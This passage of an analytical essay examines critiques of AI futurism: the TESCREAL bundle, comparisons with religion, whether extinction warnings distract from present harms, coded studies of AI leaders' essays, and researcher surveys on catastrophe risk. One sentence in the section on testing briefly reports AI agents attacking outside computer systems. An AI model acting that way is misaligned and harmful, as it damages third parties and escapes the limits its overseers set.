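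This history is a good argument against requiring permission for ordinary uses of AI, where mistakes are limited and people can correct them. It is a much weaker argument against rules such as SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, which apply to a handful of very rich companies and to disasters that might be irreversible. Andreessen writes that America failed to build its nuclear plants in the last century but "we can now, anytime we decide we want to". People died from coal smoke in the meantime, but a country can repeal a law that proves too strict, and legislators who worry that they won't get round to it can give the law an expiry date.

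## The critique of AI futurism as ideology and as religion

For part of 2023, Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. He borrowed the word from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who oppose almost everything he wrote that year. Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Torres, a philosopher, spent about ten years in the movements they now criticise. Their paper "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024) traces the pursuit of AGI back through seven linked movements to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century.

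Other critics compare AI futurism with a religion, or say that talk of superintelligence keeps people from dealing with the harm AI does now.

### The seven movements

Torres coined the acronym because describing people such as Bostrom took a string of "isms" at every mention, which had made drafts of the paper almost unreadable. The letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared.

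| Movement | Main idea | Leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian and committed to endless progress | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity is likely, and people should bring it about or steer it | Ray Kurzweil |
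| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and should | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics | Nick Beckstead |

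In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and the next three movements as variations of it. Rationalism and effective altruism fit less obviously, and Torres includes effective altruism mainly because longtermism grew out of it.

### From eugenics to AGI

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's evidence: writings by leaders in the pursuit of AGI, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members and donors, descend from eugenics through transhumanism, and have kept its prejudices. The movements also expect AGI to bring either utopia or catastrophe, so their members want to build it or control who does. Gebru and Torres conclude that this has led to a race to build a system that can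 do anything, which nobody can properly test for safety.

The shared members and donors are well documented. Yudkowsky's institute hired Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI. Goertzel had got the term from his former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud, invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

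The link between transhumanism and eugenics is also real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, while modern transhumanists hope to improve people with technology, within a single generation. Transhumanists usually add that everyone should choose for themselves, which is a large difference from the eugenics programmes under which American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. Torres thinks a voluntary programme would end up restricting freedom too. That could happen if parents felt they had to enhance their children to keep up, but Huxley's career isn't evidence that it would.

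An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon borrowed, was a committed eugenicist, but medical researchers still use his statistical methods to test drugs. Gebru and Torres answer that the prejudices have survived along with the ideas. In the 1990s Bostrom wrote on the Extropian mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom has also listed higher birth rates among less intelligent people as a possible existential risk. Other leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*.

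These quotations are fair evidence against the people who wrote them, but a collection of the worst quotations can't show that the prejudice is typical. That would require comparing members of the movements with similar people outside them. Torres would say that influential members matter more than typical ones. But even a widespread prejudice would explain the pursuit of AGI only if it gave people a reason to pursue it. The most plausible connection is the belief that intelligence is a single quantity that can be ranked and increased. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, they took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics that also set out average IQ scores by race, though they could have run the same tests with another definition.

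The claim that these movements drive the race to AGI is an inference. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres challenges doubters to explain the race without mentioning all seven movements. The singularitarians are hard to leave out, given who founded DeepMind and OpenAI. Cosmism is much easier to leave out, because Legg would surely have wanted to build AGI even under another name. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory founded by a hedge fund manager in 2023, is also pursuing AGI and has no obvious ties to the seven movements. The goal had spread through the industry by then, so the race may now continue without the ideology, even if the ideology helped start it. Torres accepts that Google and Microsoft want profits but considers this only part of the explanation.

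Gebru and Torres also make an argument about testing that doesn't depend on eugenics. Their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific uses, which engineers can test by standard methods. For example, an engineer can test a lift with the weight it has to carry. But OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can write a complete set of tests for such a system because nobody can list everything it will do. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and want researchers to build systems with defined uses instead.

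Developers test general models for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but they can test only for dangers they have thought of. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems support Gebru and Torres's conclusion better than anything they could cite in 2024. Yudkowsky could accept that conclusion too, because he also thinks nobody knows how to make a general system safe. However, narrow systems may achieve less. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow and very useful, but the recent breakthroughs in mathematics came from much more general models.

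### One worldview or several?

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI is one of the most important technologies, that the future will soon get very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* similarly objects that applying the label means blaming everyone in the bundle for the worst views of anyone in it.

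Torres replies that the movements are distinct but that their members exaggerate small differences. Torres argues that even Yudkowsky and Verdon want superintelligence to spread through the universe eventually. Yudkowsky wants people to solve alignment before anyone builds it, but Verdon doesn't want to wait. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who still cared about each other.

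For policymakers, though, the main question is whether to wait. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore agree much more about what governments should do next than Yudkowsky and Verdon do. And if the same worldview leads one person to build AGI and another to demand a treaty against it, something else must explain the decision to build it.

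Torres has also narrowed the definition of a TESCREAList. The Truthdig article counted anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. Torres now counts only people who want to create posthumans, whether as machines that replace people or as beings that people turn into. This is clearer, but it means that all TESCREALists share that vision by definition. Evidence is still needed on how many people in AI share it. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while a commenter guessed that fewer than 20% of technology workers are, but neither cites a survey.

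Readers can also mistake a prediction for a wish. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* cites Musk's remark that humanity increasingly seems to be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). When Musk used the phrase in 2014, he said he hoped it wasn't true.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes have called the TESCREAL critique a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that it describes where a worldview came from, and that Sennesh and Hughes wrote before Torres and Gebru had published anything about it. That is a good answer, since the shared offices and donors were never secret and ideas can spread without coordination.

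Torres left longtermism partly after reading about utopian movements that turned violent. Torres fears that people will excuse almost anything for the sake of a future of nearly unlimited value. Bostrom once assumed a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives and estimated the value of cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He wrote that this would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. The correct product is 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30, so his answer was ten billion times too low. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust arithmetic of this kind.

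Brennan replies that philosophers mostly treat such arguments as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who work on AI risk usually think the danger is large and near. If the risk of extinction is 1%, eliminating it saves 80 million living people on average, not counting people who haven't been born yet.

Longtermism is also an odd explanation for the rush to build AI. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* concluded that people who count all future lives should put safety far ahead of speed, and he found reasons to hurry when he counted only the living. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is murder was about people who die now in car crashes and pandemics, though *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a longtermist obligation. Concern for the far future may be a late addition to the bundle. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, told Torres that transhumanists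 from 2007 to 2010 seldom talked of sacrificing present people for future ones, and Torres agreed.

### The comparison with religion

Torres calls the bundle a religion for atheists, and scholars made similar comparisons long before ChatGPT. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for technology to the Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. He followed this hope through Francis Bacon to space flight, genetic engineering and AI, and thought it led engineers to neglect ordinary human needs.

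In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In both he found people who feel trapped in the present world, a new world about to replace it, and new bodies fit to live there. He also argued that such popular books helped AI researchers win prestige and funding.

Recent critics have also compared AI futurism to religion. The Social Science Research Council lists stages that religious and technological prophecies share, ending in a utopia that may be a heavenly kingdom or a post-scarcity society. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats Gebru and Torres's parallel between AGI and Christianity and adds that the humanity AI is supposed to save in practice excludes Black and marginalised people.

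| Theme | In Christianity | In AI futurism | Where the parallel weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break in history | Christ returns and the present age ends | The singularity | Forecasters give technical reasons that others can check |
| Salvation | God ends suffering | Superintelligence cures disease and ends scarcity | People have to build it, and it may kill them |
| Immortality | The dead rise in bodies that never decay | Medicine stops ageing, or computers run copies of minds | Nearly all the people who have already died stay dead |
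| A chosen few | God saves the faithful | A small group of experts saves the world | The experts are the rescuers, and most of them promise to rescue everyone |

Most of these parallels are weak evidence about whether the forecasts are true. If a superintelligence that could cure ageing were coming, people who described it accurately would talk about a break in history and very long lives. They would say much the same if they had unknowingly borrowed the story from the Bible, so the resemblance is about equally likely either way.

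A predicted date that keeps being pushed back would be better evidence for this critique, because a correct forecast wouldn't need to be postponed. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan writes that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. Good and the young Yudkowsky did miss their dates. But Legg's mean forecast in 2011 was 2028, and he still gave that year in 2023. Several of Altman's predictions about what AI could do have also come true.

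Changing the meaning of a prophecy is also suspicious. When Christ did not return on 22 October 1844, as the American preacher William Miller had predicted, some of Miller's followers decided that the event had taken place in heaven. The executives who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun did something similar, because they meant something much weaker by the word than Vinge did.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own language about a coming perfect age to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern faith in progress was the Christian idea of providence in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that people can answer old religious questions with ideas they did not inherit from religion. AI futurism includes both inherited and independent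 ideas. Cosmism goes back to Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead, whereas I. J. Good reached the idea of an intelligence explosion by thinking about machine design.

The comparison with religion is more useful for deciding how far to trust the forecasters than for judging their arguments, which have to be assessed separately. Someone who hopes to escape death, or who needs a purpose in life, may accept a weak argument too easily. Yudkowsky once offered the singularity as an "Interim Meaning of Life", and Goertzel expects science to achieve most of what religions have promised. Their confidence should count for less, as it would if they were recommending a company whose shares they owned.

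Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) argues that people who could credibly claim to know humanity's inevitable future have always had great political influence. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion with Torres, Gebru says she thinks this "secular religion" suits billionaires because it gives them the task of saving humanity and lets them ignore the workers they exploit. That would help explain its popularity among the rich whether or not the forecasts are true. *ASI as the New God* (2024) recommends openness about how AI systems work and make decisions, so that people are less likely to credit them with supernatural powers.

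Amodei shares some of this unease. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he called it dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms" and complained about company leaders who talk like prophets. In January 2026 he also criticised people who think about AI's dangers in a "quasi-religious" way. He left uploaded minds and space travel out of the 2024 essay, though mainly because their science fiction tone puts readers off, not because he thought them impossible. He still took the essay's title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over people who have returned to nature. But unlike religious revelations, his forecasts of cures and long lives rest on estimates that readers can check and dispute.

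### Do distant futures distract from present harms?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that debates about extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm. He thinks governments have adopted the same priorities. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned discrimination and labour but put its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models, and Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks.

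In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the industry's outlook an "ideology of technological salvation" and doubts that many of its goals, such as large settlements on Mars, are practical. He thinks that people who expect technology to solve everything come to see politics and inequality as irrelevant. In the autumn of 2026, Lennard and others called executives' warnings a distraction.

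*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the same argument in writing by Gebru and Thorstad. The argument can't show that the risk of extinction is small. After *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday, *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. Anyone who claims that one danger distracts from another has to show that concern about the first reduces concern or action about the second.

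Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. In the first experiment, the warnings of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

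One result went the other way in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so one would expect three or four to pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance.

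The experiments are good evidence about how readers react to a few headlines. But people can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while a legislature has to choose which bill to debate. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question.

Little in American lawmaking supports O'Sullivan's argument. In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing fake sexual images of real people, but it has passed nothing comparable on superintelligence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 within weeks of signing 17 other AI bills, including several on faked images and voices. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed its provisions on discrimination as well as those on dangerous models. Many of the same companies lobby against both kinds of rule, so the two camps may be wrong to treat each other as the main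 obstacle.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords described fears that AI threatens human existence as exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

The EU's AI Act is a better example for O'Sullivan. It began in 2021 as a law about present uses such as hiring and policing, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses while leaving the main rules for general-purpose models in place. But it cited missing technical standards and the burden on business, and did not appeal to superintelligence.

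Crowding out is more plausible in research. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies how algorithms affect society, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is about one dollar for every $1,500 in the original Stargate plan, but it is enough to influence which problems young academics choose. It is unclear how much of the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias or labour. Brennan notes that the foundation deliberately splits its money between helping present and future people.

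Prestige also affects the debate. When a CNN interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton about Gebru's concerns in 2023, he said they were less "existentially serious" than his own. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites critics who think elites focus on extinction because lesser AI disasters are unlikely to affect them. That may explain why some rich people worry more about extinction than about bias, but a catastrophe would also kill poor people.

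Promises, like warnings, can distract people. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its supporters can set any present harm against a future in which AGI has solved the problem. Part of the institute's 2025 case is out of date, because it relied on the view that AI can only remix what people have already made, and AI has since proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. But its example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, doesn't depend on that view. According to AI Now, Schmidt dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so the best hope is to build AI that can.

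Schmidt could turn out to be right if AI makes clean energy much cheaper. To justify the extra emissions, though, he would have to estimate how much AI will save and how soon, and compare that with what the same money would achieve if power companies spent it now on wind farms and transmission lines. AI Now adds that much of the difficulty is political. A more intelligent machine might design a better solar panel, but people would still have to agree on where to put it and who pays.

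## What comparisons of the leaders' writings and surveys of beliefs show

Critics of AI futurism mostly argue from quotations, which are easy to pick selectively. Two studies are more systematic. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scores fourteen texts by AI executives and investors, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares one essay by Altman with one by Amodei. Both examine what the leaders wrote, which is weak evidence of what they believe. Surveys have asked AI researchers about their beliefs directly, but much less is known about the beliefs of people who work for the companies.

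### Scoring fourteen texts

Héctor Pérez-Urbina, of the University of Cambridge, looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology to solve society's problems. He divides it into four habits: treating every problem as a technical one, looking for a single fix, assuming that technology is better than other remedies, and having an almost religious faith in it. He listed 19 people with power over AI and kept the seven who had written most about its effects on society: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He analysed two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. He excluded Musk and Hassabis because he found no essays or book chapters by them of at least 750 words.

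He then gave each relevant sentence one or more codes. Twelve codes mark statements of the doctrine, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more mark ways of responding to a concern about AI. Every code has a weight of 1 or 2, as in these examples:

| What the writer does in a sentence | Counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a utopian future | For the doctrine | 2 |
| Presents technology as the driver of progress | For | 2 |
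| Overvalues efficiency | For | 1 |
| Dismisses a concern or plays it down | For | 2 |
| Proposes a technical fix for a concern | For | 2 |
| Argues that a concern is mistaken | For | 1 |
| Acknowledges a risk | Against | 1 |
| Proposes a remedy that is not mainly technical | Against | 2 |

Pérez-Urbina adds up the weighted codes per 1,000 words on each side and calculates two measures:

adherence = pro − anti

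balance = min(pro, anti) / (pro + anti)

Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress and four that overvalue efficiency. That is three and two per 1,000 words, which gives a score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If the writer's responses to concerns add 2, the pro score is 10. With an anti score of 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5/15, or 0.33. This writer favours the doctrine but gives the other side a fair amount of space.

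The two most common statements of the doctrine were promises of a utopian future and claims that technology drives progress. Ten of the fourteen texts contained both. Pérez-Urbina thinks they work well together because a reader who accepts both will see AI as desirable and inevitable.

The seven men's writings differed, though. Andreessen's two essays were extremely one-sided in favour of technology, and Altman's "The Intelligence Age" also scored very high. Amodei's 2023 speech on Anthropic's safety policy scored far towards the opposite end. Pérez-Urbina calls Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" an example of "benign techno-optimism", in which the writer promises wonders but adds that technology won't deliver them by itself. He also asks whether this milder optimism helps the industry fend off more radical criticism.

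### Problems with the scores

Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself, giving more weight to the ideas he considered central. If every code in his example had a weight of 1, adherence would fall from 5 to somewhere between 1 and 4.5, depending on which codes made up the rest of the score. He doesn't report having anyone else code the texts, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have marked the same sentences.

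Some of Pérez-Urbina's codes assume what he wants to find out. A writer who names a danger and proposes a technical remedy gets 1 point against the doctrine and 2 points for it, and so scores as more devoted to technology than if he had not mentioned the danger. Most papers on AI alignment would score this way. A writer who argues that a fear is mistaken also scores for the doctrine, even if he is right. And because Pérez-Urbina defines the doctrine as *excessive* trust, counting sentences can't establish that anyone holds it. For example, whether Amodei has too much faith in AI's ability to cure diseases depends on how many it cures.

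The same problem affects his finding about risk. In thirteen of the fourteen texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical solution. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no risks. Because every text that acknowledged a risk followed this pattern, including the Amodei speech that scored as one of the most critical of the doctrine, the pattern can't be used to tell sincere warnings from token ones.

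Pérez-Urbina also reports that enthusiasm for technological salvation rose after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence is weak, because only four of the texts he compared are older than ChatGPT, and only Khosla and Pichai are represented by one text from before the launch and one from after. Both were much more enthusiastic in the later text. But Pichai's earlier text was a newspaper article on why AI needs regulation, and his later one came from a summit where governments were promoting AI.

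He adds that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious faith in technology came out after ChatGPT's launch. But so did ten of all fourteen texts, and five texts picked at random would include at least four of those ten 55% of the time. All five texts that relied most on quick fixes also came out after the launch, which would happen by chance about 13% of the time. The rise may well be real, since there was far more money in AI by then, but showing it would take many more texts.

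Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are rough guides and that a writer's score may change with the audience. Altman's score, for example, rose from moderately to extremely enthusiastic in two months of 2024, between a newspaper article about competition with authoritarian governments and an essay on his own website. His views are unlikely to have changed that much in that time.

### Four moves in two essays

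Emilio Barkett, of Columbia University, compared Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which is about a thousand words long, with Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten thousand. Pérez-Urbina also scored both essays. Barkett thinks that Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but that both use the same four moves.

In *self-exemption*, the writer distances himself from hype and then makes hyped claims of his own. Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.

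*Teleological naturalization* means presenting AI as the next stage of history, when it depends on decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman, for example, traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. He sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked".

A writer who uses *qualified acknowledgment* admits a risk but keeps the same position. Altman accepts that AI will change the labour market, but he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

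The last move, *implicit indispensability*, makes the writer's company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither man discusses his competitors, investors or revenue. Both use "we" where it could mean either humanity or the company.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different personalities would not write so similarly by choice alone. He concludes that the similarity comes from their position, because the head of a leading AI company needs to justify having so much power over the future. He accepts that imitation and shared commercial pressure may explain some of it.

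Barkett's evidence for self-exemption is good for Amodei but poor for Altman, who never says that he dislikes prophets. Barkett cites Altman's remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", but that is an admission of risk and belongs under qualified acknowledgment. That leaves three moves that the two essays clearly share.

Barkett also doesn't compare the leaders' essays with any by people outside the industry. Keynes was not selling machines when he wrote "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" in 1930, but he made two of the moves Barkett identifies. He presented abundance as the direction of history and called unemployment caused by machines "a temporary phase of maladjustment". These moves may come from writing hopefully about the future, whatever the writer's job.

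### Could a hopeful essay pass?

Barkett offers a way to distinguish self-exemption from ordinary caution. A real admission should narrow the writer's later claims, open up alternatives, or still matter by the end of the essay. A hopeful writer can meet that standard, as Altman did in his 2021 essay on wealth, where his worry about poverty led him to propose a tax on companies like his own.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can speed up, and because of them he predicts a century of progress in biology in ten years rather than one. Barkett thinks the figures make guesses look like calculations, and quotes Amodei as open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. But he ends the quotation just before Amodei explains why a hundred years of progress in one year is so unlikely. The limits narrow Amodei's claim, though not enough to make it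 modest.

The charge of implicit indispensability is much harder to avoid. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, and Barkett takes this as a sign of how the essay makes the company central. If Amodei had mentioned it twenty times, critics could have called the essay an advertisement. A writer could perhaps escape both charges by stating what his company stands to gain and describing how people might get the same benefits without it. Few chief executives would write that. This supports Barkett's point about their position, but it also means he could have predicted the result before reading the essays.

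Pérez-Urbina places Altman's and Amodei's essays far apart, while Barkett finds the same structure in both. Both findings can be right, because Pérez-Urbina measures how much space a writer gives to each side and Barkett checks only whether a rhetorical move appears. Barkett therefore counts both a single sentence about risk and several pages on the limits of AI as "qualified acknowledgment." The difference in quantity is more useful than the shared structure to someone deciding how far to trust a forecast.

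Barkett's finding that the risks have no consequences no longer fits what Amodei writes. In July 2026 Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and since then he has called for an industry-wide slowdown and delayed his company's next model, citing the dangers. Barkett attributed the pattern to the companies' position and so expected it to persist. But Anthropic and OpenAI are still competing at the frontier, with more at stake than in 2024, and both chief executives now propose limits, so the companies' position can't be the whole explanation.

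Barkett could reply that Amodei still rules out stopping, and that Lifland estimates that the delay to Anthropic's next model gains very little time. If so, the risks have changed Amodei's recommendations much more than they have changed how soon the danger arrives. This criticism is about what Amodei does, so nobody could have made it by analysing his essays. Pérez-Urbina agrees that the last step should be to compare the leaders' writings with their products, lobbying and investments.

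### What AI researchers expect

One way to test whether the leaders' hopes and fears are only public relations is to see whether researchers with nothing to sell share them. The best-known evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. They asked them to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes for humanity ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

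About 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. Of those who were optimistic overall, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So executives who promise abundance and warn of extinction are combining beliefs that are common among researchers.

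Respondents to the same survey assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Most respondents had not founded a company, so belief in something like a singularity isn't limited to founders.

Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 38% chose faster, 35% chose slower, and 27% chose the current speed. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

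Jones's model of how much risk to accept for greater wealth shows why people with similar forecasts might disagree. If an extremely bad outcome means extinction, the median answer of 5% is almost exactly the most risk he would accept for 10% annual growth, under standard economic assumptions. If AI also doubled the human lifespan, he would accept 29%. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% should therefore be roughly indifferent to taking it for growth alone, but willing to take it if they believe AI would also make lives much longer, at least if waiting would not reduce the risk.

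The exact percentages deserve little weight. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median was 5%. They asked another group for the probability of the same disaster *because people could not control AI*, and the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Researchers are also not trained forecasters. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in three.

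### Who answers, and what they are asked

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey by Grace and colleagues may have overstated researchers' fears. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about extinction might have been more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could not compare the fears of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

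Other groups gave very different answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among audience members at a Harvard event on AI risk who were asked a version of Grace's extinction question. In a forecasting survey described by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, three-quarters of participants gave more than 10%.

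People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are naturally more worried than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about it.

Survey results depend on the wording of the question as much as on the sample. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues saw this result as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets.

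The two surveys are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. People misread the surveys when they quote the 3% as the share of researchers who take extinction seriously or the 5% as the result of a calculation. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of under 8%, so their sample has the same weakness as Grace's.

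The survey results on whether AGI is inevitable are the most useful for judging the leaders. About half the researchers agreed that it is, and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that they also saw more benefits than risks. Yet 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others. DeepMind's founders held the same combination of beliefs.

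The survey can't show which belief came first. Someone convinced that AGI is coming anyway may conclude that it might as well come soon. Or someone who wants to build AGI may find it comforting to think it inevitable, since nobody is to blame for what would have happened anyway. A researcher could test these explanations by following students from before they choose a career and checking whether they start to believe AGI is inevitable before or after they take a job in AI.

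### Why people work at the companies

There seems to be no good survey of why the companies' employees do this work. About three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and Grace and colleagues asked respondents for forecasts rather than their motives. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, has invited staff at six leading companies to take an anonymous survey, but the survey covers their concerns and how they raise them.

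The journalist Jasmine Sun has come closer by interviewing AI researchers off the record and going to their parties. Qureshi, introducing a conversation with her, writes that many of these researchers expect AI to put huge numbers of people out of work, and that some think it might kill everyone, but they build it anyway. People are probably franker off the record, but Sun chose whom to talk to and nobody else can check what they told her, so her interviews can't show how common any motive is.

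Some employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave their reasons publicly. A copy of the list from 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 comments. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" that nobody would leave unilaterally. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. Nate Kratzer of Meta expected good outcomes but thought the risk of terrible ones was too high to ignore.

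These comments are good evidence that some employees hold the fears their bosses express, since criticising an employer by name is unlikely to help advertise its products. They are poor evidence about employees in general, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign. The comments also give reasons for wanting a slowdown, but not for staying in the job until one happens. Gao gives the most obvious answer, that one person leaving would not stop the race. This is true of nearly every employee, whether they stay out of concern about the risks or for the money.

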